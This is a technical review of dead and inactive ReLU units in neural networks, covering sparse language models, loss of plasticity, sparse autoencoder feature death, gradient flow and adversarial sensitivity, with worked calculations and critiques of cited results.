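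By this estimate, a deep network that loses 30 percent of its units keeps about 70 percent of its regions along a line and about 49 percent in a plane. This loss need not affect accuracy, because ordinary training uses regions inefficiently. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions*, constrained the weights of networks four units wide so that a network of depth d had 2ᵈ regions at the start and throughout the first phase of training. On simple one-dimensional curves, these networks had errors orders of magnitude lower than ordinary networks of the same size. The arrangement of the live units can evidently matter far more than losing some of them.

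*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites experiments in which the number of linear regions dropped suddenly late in training as adversarial robustness improved. Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is roughly 1/N in a network with N units, so a network with fewer live units should have slightly larger regions. They suggest this distance as a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. This argument is loose because a linear function's predicted class can change within a single region.

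### A language model with a third of its units dead

Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, trained language models in which many units died, and compared them with ordinary models. They wanted faster models, and a GPU with suitable software can skip units that output zero. They used layers with ReLU gates and added an L1 penalty, with a small coefficient, on the hidden units' outputs. The models had 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and learned from 10 to 40 billion tokens of web text.

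The layers have the same dimensions as those in the parameter example above. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, an average of 911 of the 5,632 units in a layer were active for each token without the penalty. With the recommended coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the average fell to 29, a sparsity of over 99 percent. On average across the layers, more than 30 percent of units were dead, and most of them died within about the first billion tokens. Over 28 layers, the dead units leave at least 290 million weights idle.

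The table compares versions of this model. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests of reasoning and common sense. Cross-entropy measures the error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

| Version | Active units per layer | Cross-entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1 |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4 |
| ReLU, penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2 |
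| ReLU, penalty, dead units reinitialized | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6 |
| ReLU, stronger penalty introduced late | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9 |

The last two versions were meant to prevent units from dying. In the first, Cetin and colleagues shrank the gate weights of every dead unit by 10 percent after each training step and added a little random noise. In the second, they trained without a penalty for 5,000 steps and then gradually introduced one 15 times as strong. Both methods eliminated almost all dead units.

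The accuracy figures are too close to show whether the dead units did any harm. If each of the seven tests had 1,000 questions and a model scored about 50 percent on each test, the choice of questions alone would give its average score a standard error of about 0.6 points, three times the gap between 46.4 and 46.2. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but random differences between training runs add more. The table gives one figure per version and no error bars.

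The sparse and ordinary models differ much more on individual tests than on average. At 0.5 billion parameters, both average 40.4 percent, but the sparse model scores 3.6 points lower on an easy science test and 1.9 points higher on a test of physical common sense. Some tests are also of little use for comparing models this small. CommonsenseQA offers five answers to each question, so guessing would score about 20 percent, and the models at all four sizes score between 18.6 and 22.3 percent.

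Cross-entropy is a better guide because it averages over a very large number of predictions. The penalty raised it by 0.042, so the typical probability the model gave the correct next token fell by about 4 percent. Reinitializing the dead units did not undo this, so the increase seems to come from the penalty itself. But the penalty stayed on during that experiment and the model still used only 29 units per token, so the result does not show what the model could have done with all its units free to respond.

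Stronger penalties lowered accuracy. Cetin and colleagues report essentially no drop up to a coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but one of their tables lists an accuracy of 44.8 percent at that value, about 1.5 points below the unpenalized model. A stronger penalty kills more units and also weakens the live ones, so the drop cannot be attributed to dead units alone.

### Reviving units by removing weights

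Dead units are easier to study in small image classifiers because researchers can train many versions of the network. In *Synaptic Stripping*, Whitaker and Whitley revive dead units by deleting some of their incoming weights. After each pass through the training data, they run the network on a validation set and find the units that output zero for every example. They delete the most negative 10 percent of each dead unit's incoming weights and continue training, repeating the step if the unit stays dead.

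Suppose a dead unit has weights of −3, −1 and 2, no bias, and inputs that are all 1. Its pre-activation is −2. Deleting the weight of −3 raises the pre-activation to 1, and the unit switches on. Inputs from earlier ReLUs are never negative, so deleting a negative weight on such an input never lowers the pre-activation.

Whitaker and Whitley first tried this on fully connected networks of nine sizes, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. In one network with four layers of 1,024 units, 2,610 of the 4,096 units were dead on CIFAR-10, and only 13 percent of the weights were in use. Stripping cut the dead units to 53 and raised the share of weights in use to 59 percent, but accuracy fell from 55.0 to 54.7 percent. Their table shows that accuracy rose in 14 of the 18 combinations of size and dataset, fell in three and stayed the same in one, although they conclude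 that stripping improved it in every experiment. Only one change was larger than half a percentage point.

They then tested vision transformers, image classifiers with an architecture similar to a language model's. Each arrow in the table points from the ordinary ReLU network to the stripped one.

| Dataset | Dead units | Accuracy, clean images (%) | Accuracy, corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
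| CIFAR-10 | 1,511 → 9 | 88.75 → 89.29 | 79.14 → 80.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,051 → 2 | 61.27 → 61.57 | 49.39 → 50.17 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2,001 → 4 | 97.08 → 97.37 | 92.26 → 93.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 995 → 2 | 38.81 → 38.87 | 26.21 → 26.61 |

The corrupted images contain distortions such as noise, blur, pixelation and snow. Whitaker and Whitley call accuracy on these images robustness, but it differs from adversarial robustness because the distortions were not chosen to fool these particular networks. A network that classifies blurred images accurately may still fail against projected gradient descent. The paper includes no adversarial attacks.

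The gains are modest evidence even about corruption, since they are all below one point and each figure comes from the better of two runs. There is also no comparison with a network that lost the same number of weights from live units, so some of the benefit could come from pruning itself. A version with GELU, which has no dead units in this sense, also beat the ordinary ReLU network on corrupted images in all four datasets, which makes it a little more likely that units stuck at zero do some harm.

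The reported gain in usable weights is uncertain too. Whitaker and Whitley report that 65 percent of weights were in use on CIFAR-10 before stripping and 87 percent after. But they describe seven layers of 1,536 units, or 10,752 units in total, so 1,511 dead units should leave about 86 percent of the weights in use even without stripping.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network with enough live units for its current task may need the others when the task changes, but if they are dead, they get no gradient to adapt with. Researchers call a decline in the ability to learn new things "loss of plasticity", as distinct from forgetting, in which performance on old tasks gets worse.

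Sokar and colleagues studied dormant units in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Their main example was DQN, which plays Atari games by predicting the future score each action will lead to. The share of dormant units in its network rose steadily during training. Part of each training target comes from the agent's own predictions, so the targets keep changing as it learns.

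Sokar and colleagues tested whether moving targets were responsible by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant units fell over time with fixed labels but rose sharply each time the researchers reshuffled the labels. They also trained agents on a fixed collection of recorded games, so that the inputs no longer changed. The number of dormant units still grew with the usual moving targets but fell with fixed ones. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

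Deleting the dormant units during training did not affect the agent's score, so on the current task they were only wasted parameters. But when Sokar and colleagues tested later learning by training an agent with many dormant units to imitate a better agent, its performance got worse, while a newly initialized network kept improving. The older network differed from the new one in all its weights, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dormancy.

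One remedy, ReDo (short for "recycling dormant neurons"), regularly gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the recycled unit doesn't disturb the network's output. Because the unit is now active for some inputs, its outgoing weights get a gradient and can move away from zero, which then lets the incoming weights learn too.

DQN usually performs worse if it makes more gradient updates per step of play. On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented this decline and worked better than either weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, or periodically resetting a whole layer. Making the network two or four times as wide helped much less and left the share of dormant units about the same.

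Sokar and colleagues also tried recycling random units or the most active ones, and both choices ruined performance. This shows that dormant units are safe to replace, but not that they caused the loss of plasticity, since fresh random units might help even if the loss had another cause.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found the same kind of decline in image classification. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to build a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. The tasks did not get harder, but networks that scored up to 88 percent on early tasks did little better than a linear model, or worse than one, by the 2,000th.

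In another experiment, a network learned the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. By the end, its accuracy was 5 percent lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100 classes, and the number of units active less than 1 percent of the time had risen quickly. A network that controlled a simulated ant improved at walking for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, and most of the network's units had become dormant.

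Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, reinitializes a tiny share of little-used units at each step. It prevented the decline in both image experiments and, combined with a small penalty on large weights, largely prevented it for the ant. But the failing networks' units had also become more alike, not just more often dormant, and the weights in the ant's network had grown. In the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights alone maintained plasticity, even though it did not target inactive units.

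### Cause or symptom

More recent work mostly treats dormancy as one of several contributors. *SingularClip* (2026) lists two others. Adam's running averages can carry over from old tasks and push the weights in the wrong direction on a new one. The effective learning rate can also fall, for example when weights grow so large that steps of the usual size are tiny relative to them.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for a cause of plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the embedding table. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly the copy's error fell.

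All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer for each new language, so out-of-date optimizer averages cannot explain the result. They also measured dormant units, weight growth and attention heads that no longer contributed usefully, but none of these clearly explained the slowdown. The models use GELU, so their units can become nearly inactive without losing their gradient completely.

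*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is milder when tasks change gradually than when they change abruptly. Abrupt changes are not necessary for a decline, though, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found one in models trained on a constant mixture of languages.

Studies that compare different remedies give mixed support to dormancy as an explanation:

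- In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large agents with all their connections developed more dormant units and weaker gradients late in training. Large agents with many of their connections removed largely avoided both problems. Dormancy and plasticity moved together here, but the missing connections could have affected each of them separately. The result also shows that a network can have fewer weights and still learn better.
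- *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) replaced dormancy with its own measure, stagnation, as the rule for choosing which units to reset in ReDo and a similar method. Teams of agents then performed better, which suggests that low activity is not the best sign of a unit that needs resetting.
- *Load Balancing Neurons* finds that weight size, another common warning sign, does not track dormancy. The most dormant network ranked only fifth in weight size. One reason is that weight decay shrinks the weights of a dormant unit while no gradient pushes back, so widespread dormancy can hide growth elsewhere in the network.

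He and Liu reset what they define as silent units in an agent that chooses the quality of streamed video. The resets raised its performance score by 178 percent when the available bandwidth alternated between high and low, but by only 1.6 percent on ordinary network recordings. Resets evidently help most when conditions change sharply, but this experiment, like those on ReDo, cannot separate the harm done by inactive units from the benefit of adding fresh ones.

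### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Dead units do more obvious harm in sparse autoencoders. Language models and other networks seem to store more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate them by learning one feature for each concept. If 70 percent of an autoencoder's 32,000 features are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts separately, and a live feature may have to combine several.

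*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that, with the same autoencoder design, the share of dead features ranges from under 5 percent to over 95 percent depending on the model being studied. It was close to zero for the language model GPT-2 and 72 percent for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

The main cause is a large constant offset in the source model's activations. If μ is the average activation vector and w holds a feature's incoming weights, the pre-activation at the start of training is

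w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, the second term can never raise the total above zero, and the feature is dead from the start. Let γ be the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, which measures the offset relative to normal variation. For random weights and roughly normal activations, the chance that a feature starts out dead is

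P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

where C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. This gives about 1 in 100,000 for γ = 1, 20 percent for γ = 5 and 39 percent for γ = 15, and it approaches one half as γ grows.

Many autoencoders also keep only the k largest features for each input. With a large offset, nearly the same features are kept every time and the rest are never used. If 64 of 8,192 features can be active at once, a similar formula predicts that about 98 percent are dead at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the death rate was 0.82 for features that ReLU switches off and 0.89 for features that are never among the k largest.

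Training can revive some of these features, but only as the autoencoder slowly learns the offset. When γ was high, 75 to 90 percent were still dead after 2 million steps. Subtracting the average activation beforehand works much better. It cut the share of features dead at the start from 98 percent to under 5 percent for AlphaFold3, and from 83 percent to almost none for ESM3, another protein model. On ESM3, the corrected autoencoder also found more biological concepts than an uncorrected one with four times as many features.

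Features can also die because the concepts overlap. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,024 known features in 256 dimensions. When the features were strongly correlated, an autoencoder that kept only the largest values lost over 95 percent of its features. Their method, which penalizes rarely used features more heavily and also penalizes squared outputs, lost about 41 percent. They gave none of the autoencoders the extra training signals that developers often use to revive dead features, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

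## Why trained networks activate few units, and what this does to gradients

A ReLU network starts training with about half of its units active on any given input, but often ends with far fewer. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) measured this drop in transformers and tried to find out what causes it.

### How sparse trained transformers become

Li and colleagues' main example is T5-Base, a language model with 12 encoder layers, which read the input text, and 12 decoder layers, which produce the output. The MLP in each layer has 3,072 ReLU units. During training, the share of active units fell from about 50 percent to an average of 2.7 percent, or about 83 units in each layer per token. Individual layers ended between 1.1 and 12.0 percent. The figures were nearly the same on training text and new text. Image-classifying transformers also became sparse.

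Deeper and wider models were sparser. In a 32-layer version of T5, many middle layers activated less than 1 percent of their units, which happened in none of the shallower versions. Widening the layers raised the number of units active per token but lowered the percentage. Convolutional image classifiers also became sparse, but every layer kept over 10 percent of its units active.

Some recent language models use squared ReLU, which outputs z² for positive z and zero otherwise. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one with 162 million parameters, and its share of zeros rose from about 50 to 82 percent. In Nemotron-H, a finished model with 8 billion parameters, they found 92.7 percent zeros, with at least 91.7 percent in every batch of text. *SparSEEty* (2026) reports that in models with ReLU or squared ReLU, the average unit is on for 1.5 to 26 percent of tokens, depending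 on the model. The link between size and sparsity evidently doesn't hold across model families, since Nemotron-H is about 36 times as large as T5-Base but has a larger share of its units on.

### Sparse layers with and without dead units

In T5, different tokens activate different units. Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a trained T5-Base and counted how often each unit in the first encoder layer was active. About 93.5 percent of the units were active for less than 10 percent of tokens, but 99 percent were active for more than 1 percent. No unit was dead, since even the least active one was active for about 0.001 percent of tokens, or roughly four tokens. The other layers looked similar.

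In the OPT models that Voita and colleagues studied, by contrast, all the dead units are in the first half of the network, where the remaining units also activate least often. Larger OPT models have more dead units.

Sample size cannot explain the disagreement. Voita and colleagues used about 50 times as many tokens as Li and colleagues, so they should have found fewer apparently dead units. Li and colleagues show only the first layer in detail, but this doesn't explain the disagreement either, because OPT's dead units are in the first half of the network.

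In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU units per layer and counted the active units both for single tokens and over a batch of 8,192 tokens.

| Layer | On for a given token, after training (%) | On at least once in a batch, after training (%) | On at least once in the first training batch (%) |
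|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 13.3 | 97.0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 79.3 | 93.2 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 71.0 | 90.9 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 95.6 | 87.5 |

The first and last layers are about equally sparse on a single token. But nearly all of the last layer's units activate at least once in the batch, as in T5, while only about one in eight of the first layer's units do, which is closer to OPT. The batch has only 8,192 tokens, so some of the inactive units may just activate rarely. That can't explain much of the difference from T5, because a unit that activates on 1 percent of tokens would almost certainly activate at least once in a batch that size.

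Width is a more likely reason. The largest OPT model has 36,864 units per layer, 12 times as many as T5-Base. When Wild and Anderson trained narrower models, a larger share of the units activated in each batch. Architecture also matters. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead units, and Voita and colleagues point out that it applies layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, after each block instead of before it.

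Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that about 23 percent of first-layer units were dead in a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and 21.5 percent in Phi-2, which uses GELU, but almost none in Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen, which use SiLU. They suspect that SiLU keeps units alive. But part of the gap may come from how they count, since they call a GELU or SiLU unit dead if its output always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. A GELU unit meets this condition if its pre-activations are all below about −1.5, while for a SiLU unit the threshold is about −3.5.

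Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, such as particular words, so a large model can dedicate units to these patterns and leave the rest idle, while later layers handle too many concepts for that. An experiment by Wild and Anderson counts against the idea that each layer needs a fixed number of units. They trained a new model with only as many units in each layer as the original model had used. If the idea were right, the new model would have used nearly all of its units, but it left about the same share of each layer unused as the original and performed worse.

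Unused units could also be removed during training. After 50,000 of a million training steps, Wild and Anderson took every unit that was off throughout one batch and held it at zero from then on. This removed about 30 percent of the units with no measurable effect on accuracy, whereas removing the same number at random ruined the model. Earlier in training, inactivity was a less reliable sign that a unit would stay unused. In the last layer, 12 percent of the units were off throughout the first batch but came into use later.

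### Why training switches units off

Image transformers activate few units even when they are trained on data with the structure removed. Li and colleagues trained them with completely random labels, and every layer still ended with less than 10 percent of its units on. The same was true when they replaced the images with random pixels. Sparsity therefore doesn't seem to require structure in the data, such as distinct categories that let units for recognizing dogs stay off when the image shows a car.

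Li and colleagues also tested whether networks become sparse because they have more capacity than they need to fit their training data. They generated new random images and labels throughout training, so the network never saw an example twice and had nothing to fit. Some middle layers were denser than in ordinary training, with 10 to 20 percent of units on, but this is still far below the initial 50 percent. They concluded that the cause probably lies in the training process.

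#### The first gradient step

They support this with a calculation for the last hidden layer of a network at initialization. Let hᵢ be the output of unit i and vᵢ the vector of its outgoing weights, so that the network's output is f = h₁v₁ + … + hₘvₘ. With a target y and the squared-error loss L = ½‖f − y‖², the slope of the loss with respect to the pre-activation of an active unit k is

∂L/∂zₖ = vₖ · (f − y) = hₖ‖vₖ‖² + Σ hᵢ(vᵢ · vₖ) − vₖ · y

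where the sum runs over all units other than k. At initialization, the outgoing weights are random with mean zero, independent of one another and unrelated to the target. Averaged over the possible weights, the sum and the last term are therefore zero. What remains is hₖ times the average of ‖vₖ‖², which is positive, so on average gradient descent lowers the pre-activation of every active unit.

Intuitively, an untrained unit adds a random vector to the network's output, so the output improves on average when the unit adds less. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy loss.

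The argument has several limits:

- It covers only the first step. After that, the outgoing weights depend on the targets, and if vₖ points towards y, the last term can make the slope negative and raise the unit's output.
- It covers only the last hidden layer, although Li and colleagues found sparsity at every depth. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) makes both of these objections and proposes an explanation for all layers, based on a tendency of training to settle where small weight changes barely affect the loss.
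- It is a statement about averages. For any one unit, the random terms may well be larger than the term that survives.
- The average push is proportional to hₖ, so it fades as the output approaches zero. By itself it makes outputs smaller but does not turn units off. A unit's weights are shared by all inputs, however, so a step that lowers a strong response to one input can push a weak response to a similar input below zero.

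Later training continues in the predicted direction. In BERT, another language model, Li and colleagues found that the average pre-activation started at zero and soon turned negative. This happened with ReLU, GELU and sigmoid, but not with tanh, and the tanh network did not become sparse. The difference makes sense if training favours small outputs, because tanh is zero at z = 0, while the other three functions approach zero as z becomes very negative.

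#### Large steps

Large optimizer steps may also cause sparsity. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them among the candidate explanations for sparsity in a reinforcement-learning agent. It cites work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which large steps made the weights oscillate, and the oscillation favoured sparse solutions. The proof behind this idea covers only very simple two-layer networks.

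The experimental support is mixed. Li and colleagues found that higher learning rates gave sparser activations in two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. In Wild and Anderson's model, raising the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 lowered the share of units used in a batch from 77 to 70 percent, but a further increase to 0.005 made no difference. The third layer, however, used more of its units at 0.003 than at 0.001.

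Wild and Anderson also argue that units do not die because of a few unlucky steps, since hardly any turned off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because if their schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over the full million steps, the rate was still within 1 percent of its peak at step 50,000, and most of the units that turned off had done so by then.

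### How sparsity affects gradients

An inactive unit passes no gradient back to the layers below, so a network with few active units might have very small gradients in its early layers. The size of this effect is easy to estimate for a network without normalization or residual connections.

Suppose each layer has n units, a fraction p of them are on, and the weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Let δᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the pre-activation of unit i in one layer. For unit j in the layer below, the chain rule gives

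δⱼ = ReLU′(zⱼ) × (w₁ⱼδ₁ + w₂ⱼδ₂ + … + wₙⱼδₙ)

1. Each product wᵢⱼδᵢ has mean zero and variance σ² Var(δ), if the weights are independent of the slopes δᵢ.
2. The sum has n such terms, so its variance is nσ² Var(δ).
3. The factor ReLU′(zⱼ) is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If it is independent of the sum, it multiplies the variance by p.

Going down one layer therefore multiplies the variance of the gradient by

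n × σ² × p

He initialization sets σ² = 2/n, which makes the multiplier 2p. When half the units are active, the multiplier is 1 and the gradient stays the same size at any depth. When only 3 percent are active, the multiplier is 0.06, so after ten layers the variance has shrunk by a factor of more than a trillion and the typical gradient is less than a millionth of its original size.

For squared ReLU, the slope of an active unit is 2z instead of 1, so the average squared slope replaces p, and how strongly units respond matters as well as how many do. With either function, the backward pass needs only the positive pre-activations and their positions. Zhu and colleagues stored only these, which cut memory per token by about 30 percent in their two models without changing the gradients.

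#### Why trained networks still learn

The independence assumption is reasonable for a wide network with random weights, but training breaks it. Trained weights depend on one another and determine both which units are active and what the error is. If the active units tend to have strong connections to active units in the next layer, more gradient gets through than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a useful guide for networks that start out sparse, but at best a rough warning for those that become sparse during training.

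Larger weights can make up for inactive units. To bring the multiplier back to 1 at p = 0.03, the weight variance has to be about 17 times the He value, so the weights are about four times as large. But this adjustment alone is not enough for a network designed to start out sparse. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (2024) tested ReLUs that switch on only above a positive threshold, with weights chosen to keep the gradient steady. The networks failed to train once the initial sparsity was high enough. The threshold makes the forward signal unstable, because if the pre-activations become slightly smaller, fewer units pass the threshold and the next layer's pre-activations become smaller still. Dent and Tanner (2026), in *How Controlling the Variance can Improve Training Stability of Sparsely Activated DNNs*, show that starting with a larger pre-activation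 variance makes training more stable, and report training networks with up to 90 percent sparsity.

Normalization changes the result more fundamentally. Suppose each layer divides its pre-activations by their standard deviation s before applying ReLU. The gradient is then divided by s on the way back, so its variance is multiplied by nσ²p/s². If active units have an average squared output of a², then s² is about nσ²pa², and the multiplier becomes

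nσ²p / (nσ²pa²) = 1/a²

The weight variance and the active fraction both cancel, ignoring the smaller effect of the gradient that flows through s. Gradients in a normalized network can still shrink or grow, but having few active units is not enough to make them vanish.

Residual connections also help, by giving the gradient a path around each block. If the block alone would multiply the gradient's variance by g, and the two paths are independent, the total multiplier is 1 + g. Suppose g is 1 when half the units are active and 0.06 when 3 percent are. Over 12 blocks, the variance grows about 4,000-fold in the first case and only doubles in the second, so sparsity makes the gradient steadier in this example.

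Transformers have both normalization and residual connections, which is probably why T5 can train with 97 percent of its units off. When Li and colleagues removed the residual connection around the MLP in one layer of a larger T5, that layer's sparsity changed very differently during training, and accuracy fell by 1.6 percent.

A unit's own weights learn only from the tokens that activate it, and a skip connection around the block doesn't change this. For most units in T5, this is not a serious problem. Li and colleagues trained on batches of about 131,000 encoder tokens, so a unit that is active on 2.7 percent of them still learns from about 3,500 tokens at every step. The least active unit they found would learn from about one token per step.

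### Sparsity without exact zeros

Most current language models use SiLU or GELU in gated layers, where almost no activation is exactly zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) therefore measures how many activations a model can do without. Its top-p rule keeps the activations with the largest absolute values until they make up a chosen share of the total absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. This p is unrelated to the active fraction above. For the activations 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and −0.4, whose absolute values add up to 10, a share of 80 percent keeps only the 5 and the −3, which gives 60 percent sparsity.

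Szatkowski and colleagues apply the rule in every layer, lower the share step by step, and test the model on nine sets of questions. They define critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99 percent of its original accuracy. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 3 models. The gate is the output of the activation function, and the hidden output is the gate multiplied by the up-projection.

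| Model | Critical sparsity, gate (%) | Critical sparsity, hidden output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 22.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 28.5 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 42.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 53.0 | 74.1 |

Larger Gemma models can do without a larger share of their activations. Llama models show a weaker trend, from 44 percent of hidden outputs at 1 billion parameters to 52 percent at 8 billion. In Qwen 2.5 the share is 71 percent at 3 billion parameters, 61 at 7 billion, 72 at 14 billion and 66 at 32 billion. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that the Qwen trend is uneven because the larger models have different proportions from the smaller ones.

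Training also affects how many hidden outputs a model can lose. The largest Gemma model could lose 84 percent after Google trained it to follow instructions, 10 points more than the original. Critical sparsity also varied considerably between tasks, so the average over nine tasks is not a safe limit for others. However, the rule is very simple, and Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds that a method adapted to each layer could exceed.

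These percentages are not comparable with the 97 percent of zeros in T5, because those zeros are exact and skipping them changes nothing, while top-p discards small numbers, which slightly reduces accuracy. The percentages also do not show how much gradient gets through. A hidden output is the product of a gate and an up-projection. If the gate is 2 and the up-projection is 0, the output is zero, but the up-projection's weights still get a gradient because changing them would change the output. Top-p may therefore remove a unit that is learning quickly.

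The hidden outputs tolerate the most sparsity, but a model has to compute them before the small ones can be identified. *Prox* (2026) describes methods that avoid some of this computation by choosing units based on the gate or the up-projection alone, or by dropping small inputs to the layer. Another option is to bring back exact zeros. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) reports that changing a trained model's activation function, then continuing training with a loss that encourages sparsity, makes its MLP layers sparse without lowering its quality.

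## How inactive units affect sensitivity to perturbed inputs

An inactive unit blocks the gradient to both the input and its own weights, so a network with few active units may look hard to attack. The protection this gives depends on how far the inactive units are from switching on.

### The input gradient without inactive units

Take a ReLU network with K hidden layers, weight matrices W₁ to W_K and output weights v. For an input x, let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in layer k that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Applying the chain rule layer by layer gives the input gradient:

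∇f(x) = vᵀ D_K W_K … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

Multiplying Wₖ by Dₖ sets the rows of inactive units to zero, so deleting those rows and the matching columns of the next matrix leaves the product unchanged. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000 units each, with 30 active in each, only 900 of the million weights between them affect the gradient at x.

As long as a perturbation leaves the activation pattern unchanged, this gradient gives the exact change in the output. Under an l∞ budget ε, an attacker can increase the output most by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its partial derivative. The output then changes by ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values.

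### Dead units that an attack can switch on

Suppose a unit outputs zero on every data point and every point within ε of one. Deleting it does not change the network's output at any of these points, so clean accuracy stays the same. Robust accuracy also stays the same, because the same perturbations succeed. Projected gradient descent takes the same steps as before. A unit that is dead on the data can therefore affect a finished network's robustness only if it is active at some point within ε of a data point.

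For a unit in the first layer, a short calculation separates the two cases. A perturbation δ changes the pre-activation from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·δ. Since each δⱼ lies between −ε and ε, the largest possible value of wⱼδⱼ is ε|wⱼ|, and the largest possible value of w·δ is ε‖w‖₁. The unit stays dead on the whole perturbation set exactly when

(largest w·x + b on the data) + ε‖w‖₁ ≤ 0

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses the same step to certify linear classifiers. If the attacker must also keep pixels within a permitted range, the condition is still sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. For deeper units, the perturbation passes through earlier layers first, so the calculation requires a bound on how much those layers' outputs can change.

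ε‖w‖₁ can be large when a unit has thousands of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 pixel values. For a first-layer unit with He initialization, ‖w‖₁ is about 62, so changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 (on a 0 to 1 scale) can raise the pre-activation by about 2. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the standard deviation of the unit's pre-activation over random weights is only about 0.7. An attacker could therefore switch on a unit that is more than two standard deviations below its threshold. But different units need different perturbations, so no single attack can do this to all of them.

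#### The four-unit network under attack

The four-unit network from the start computes f = h₁ − h₂ + 10h₃ + 10h₄, with h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − 1.05) and h₄ = ReLU(x₁ − 3). Both h₃ and h₄ are dead on the data, which lie in the square between −1 and 1. Both have weights (1, 0), so ‖w‖₁ = 1. With ε = 0.1, the condition for h₃ gives −0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05, which is positive, so an attack can switch it on. For h₄, it gives −2 + 0.1 = −1.9, so h₄ stays dead.

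At x = (1, 0), only h₁ and h₂ are on. Their slopes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the gradient of f is (0, 2), which predicts a change of at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The perturbation (0.1, 0.1) does much more:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0.1) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.7 |

The output changes by 0.7, of which h₃ contributes 0.5.

This can change a prediction. At (1, −0.2), f is −0.4, and the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) raises it to 0.3, changing the class from negative to positive. Without h₃, no perturbation within the budget could raise f above −0.2, so the class would stay negative. Deleting h₃ would therefore improve robustness without changing any prediction on the data, whereas deleting h₄ would have no effect.

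The gradient at the clean input does not reflect this because its x₁ component is zero. An attack that starts there moves only x₂ and never reaches the region where h₃ is on. Random starting points help, because a quarter of the starts around (1, −0.2) have x₁ above 1.05, where the gradient is (10, 2). An attack that misses such regions makes a network look more robust than it is, which is one form of gradient masking.

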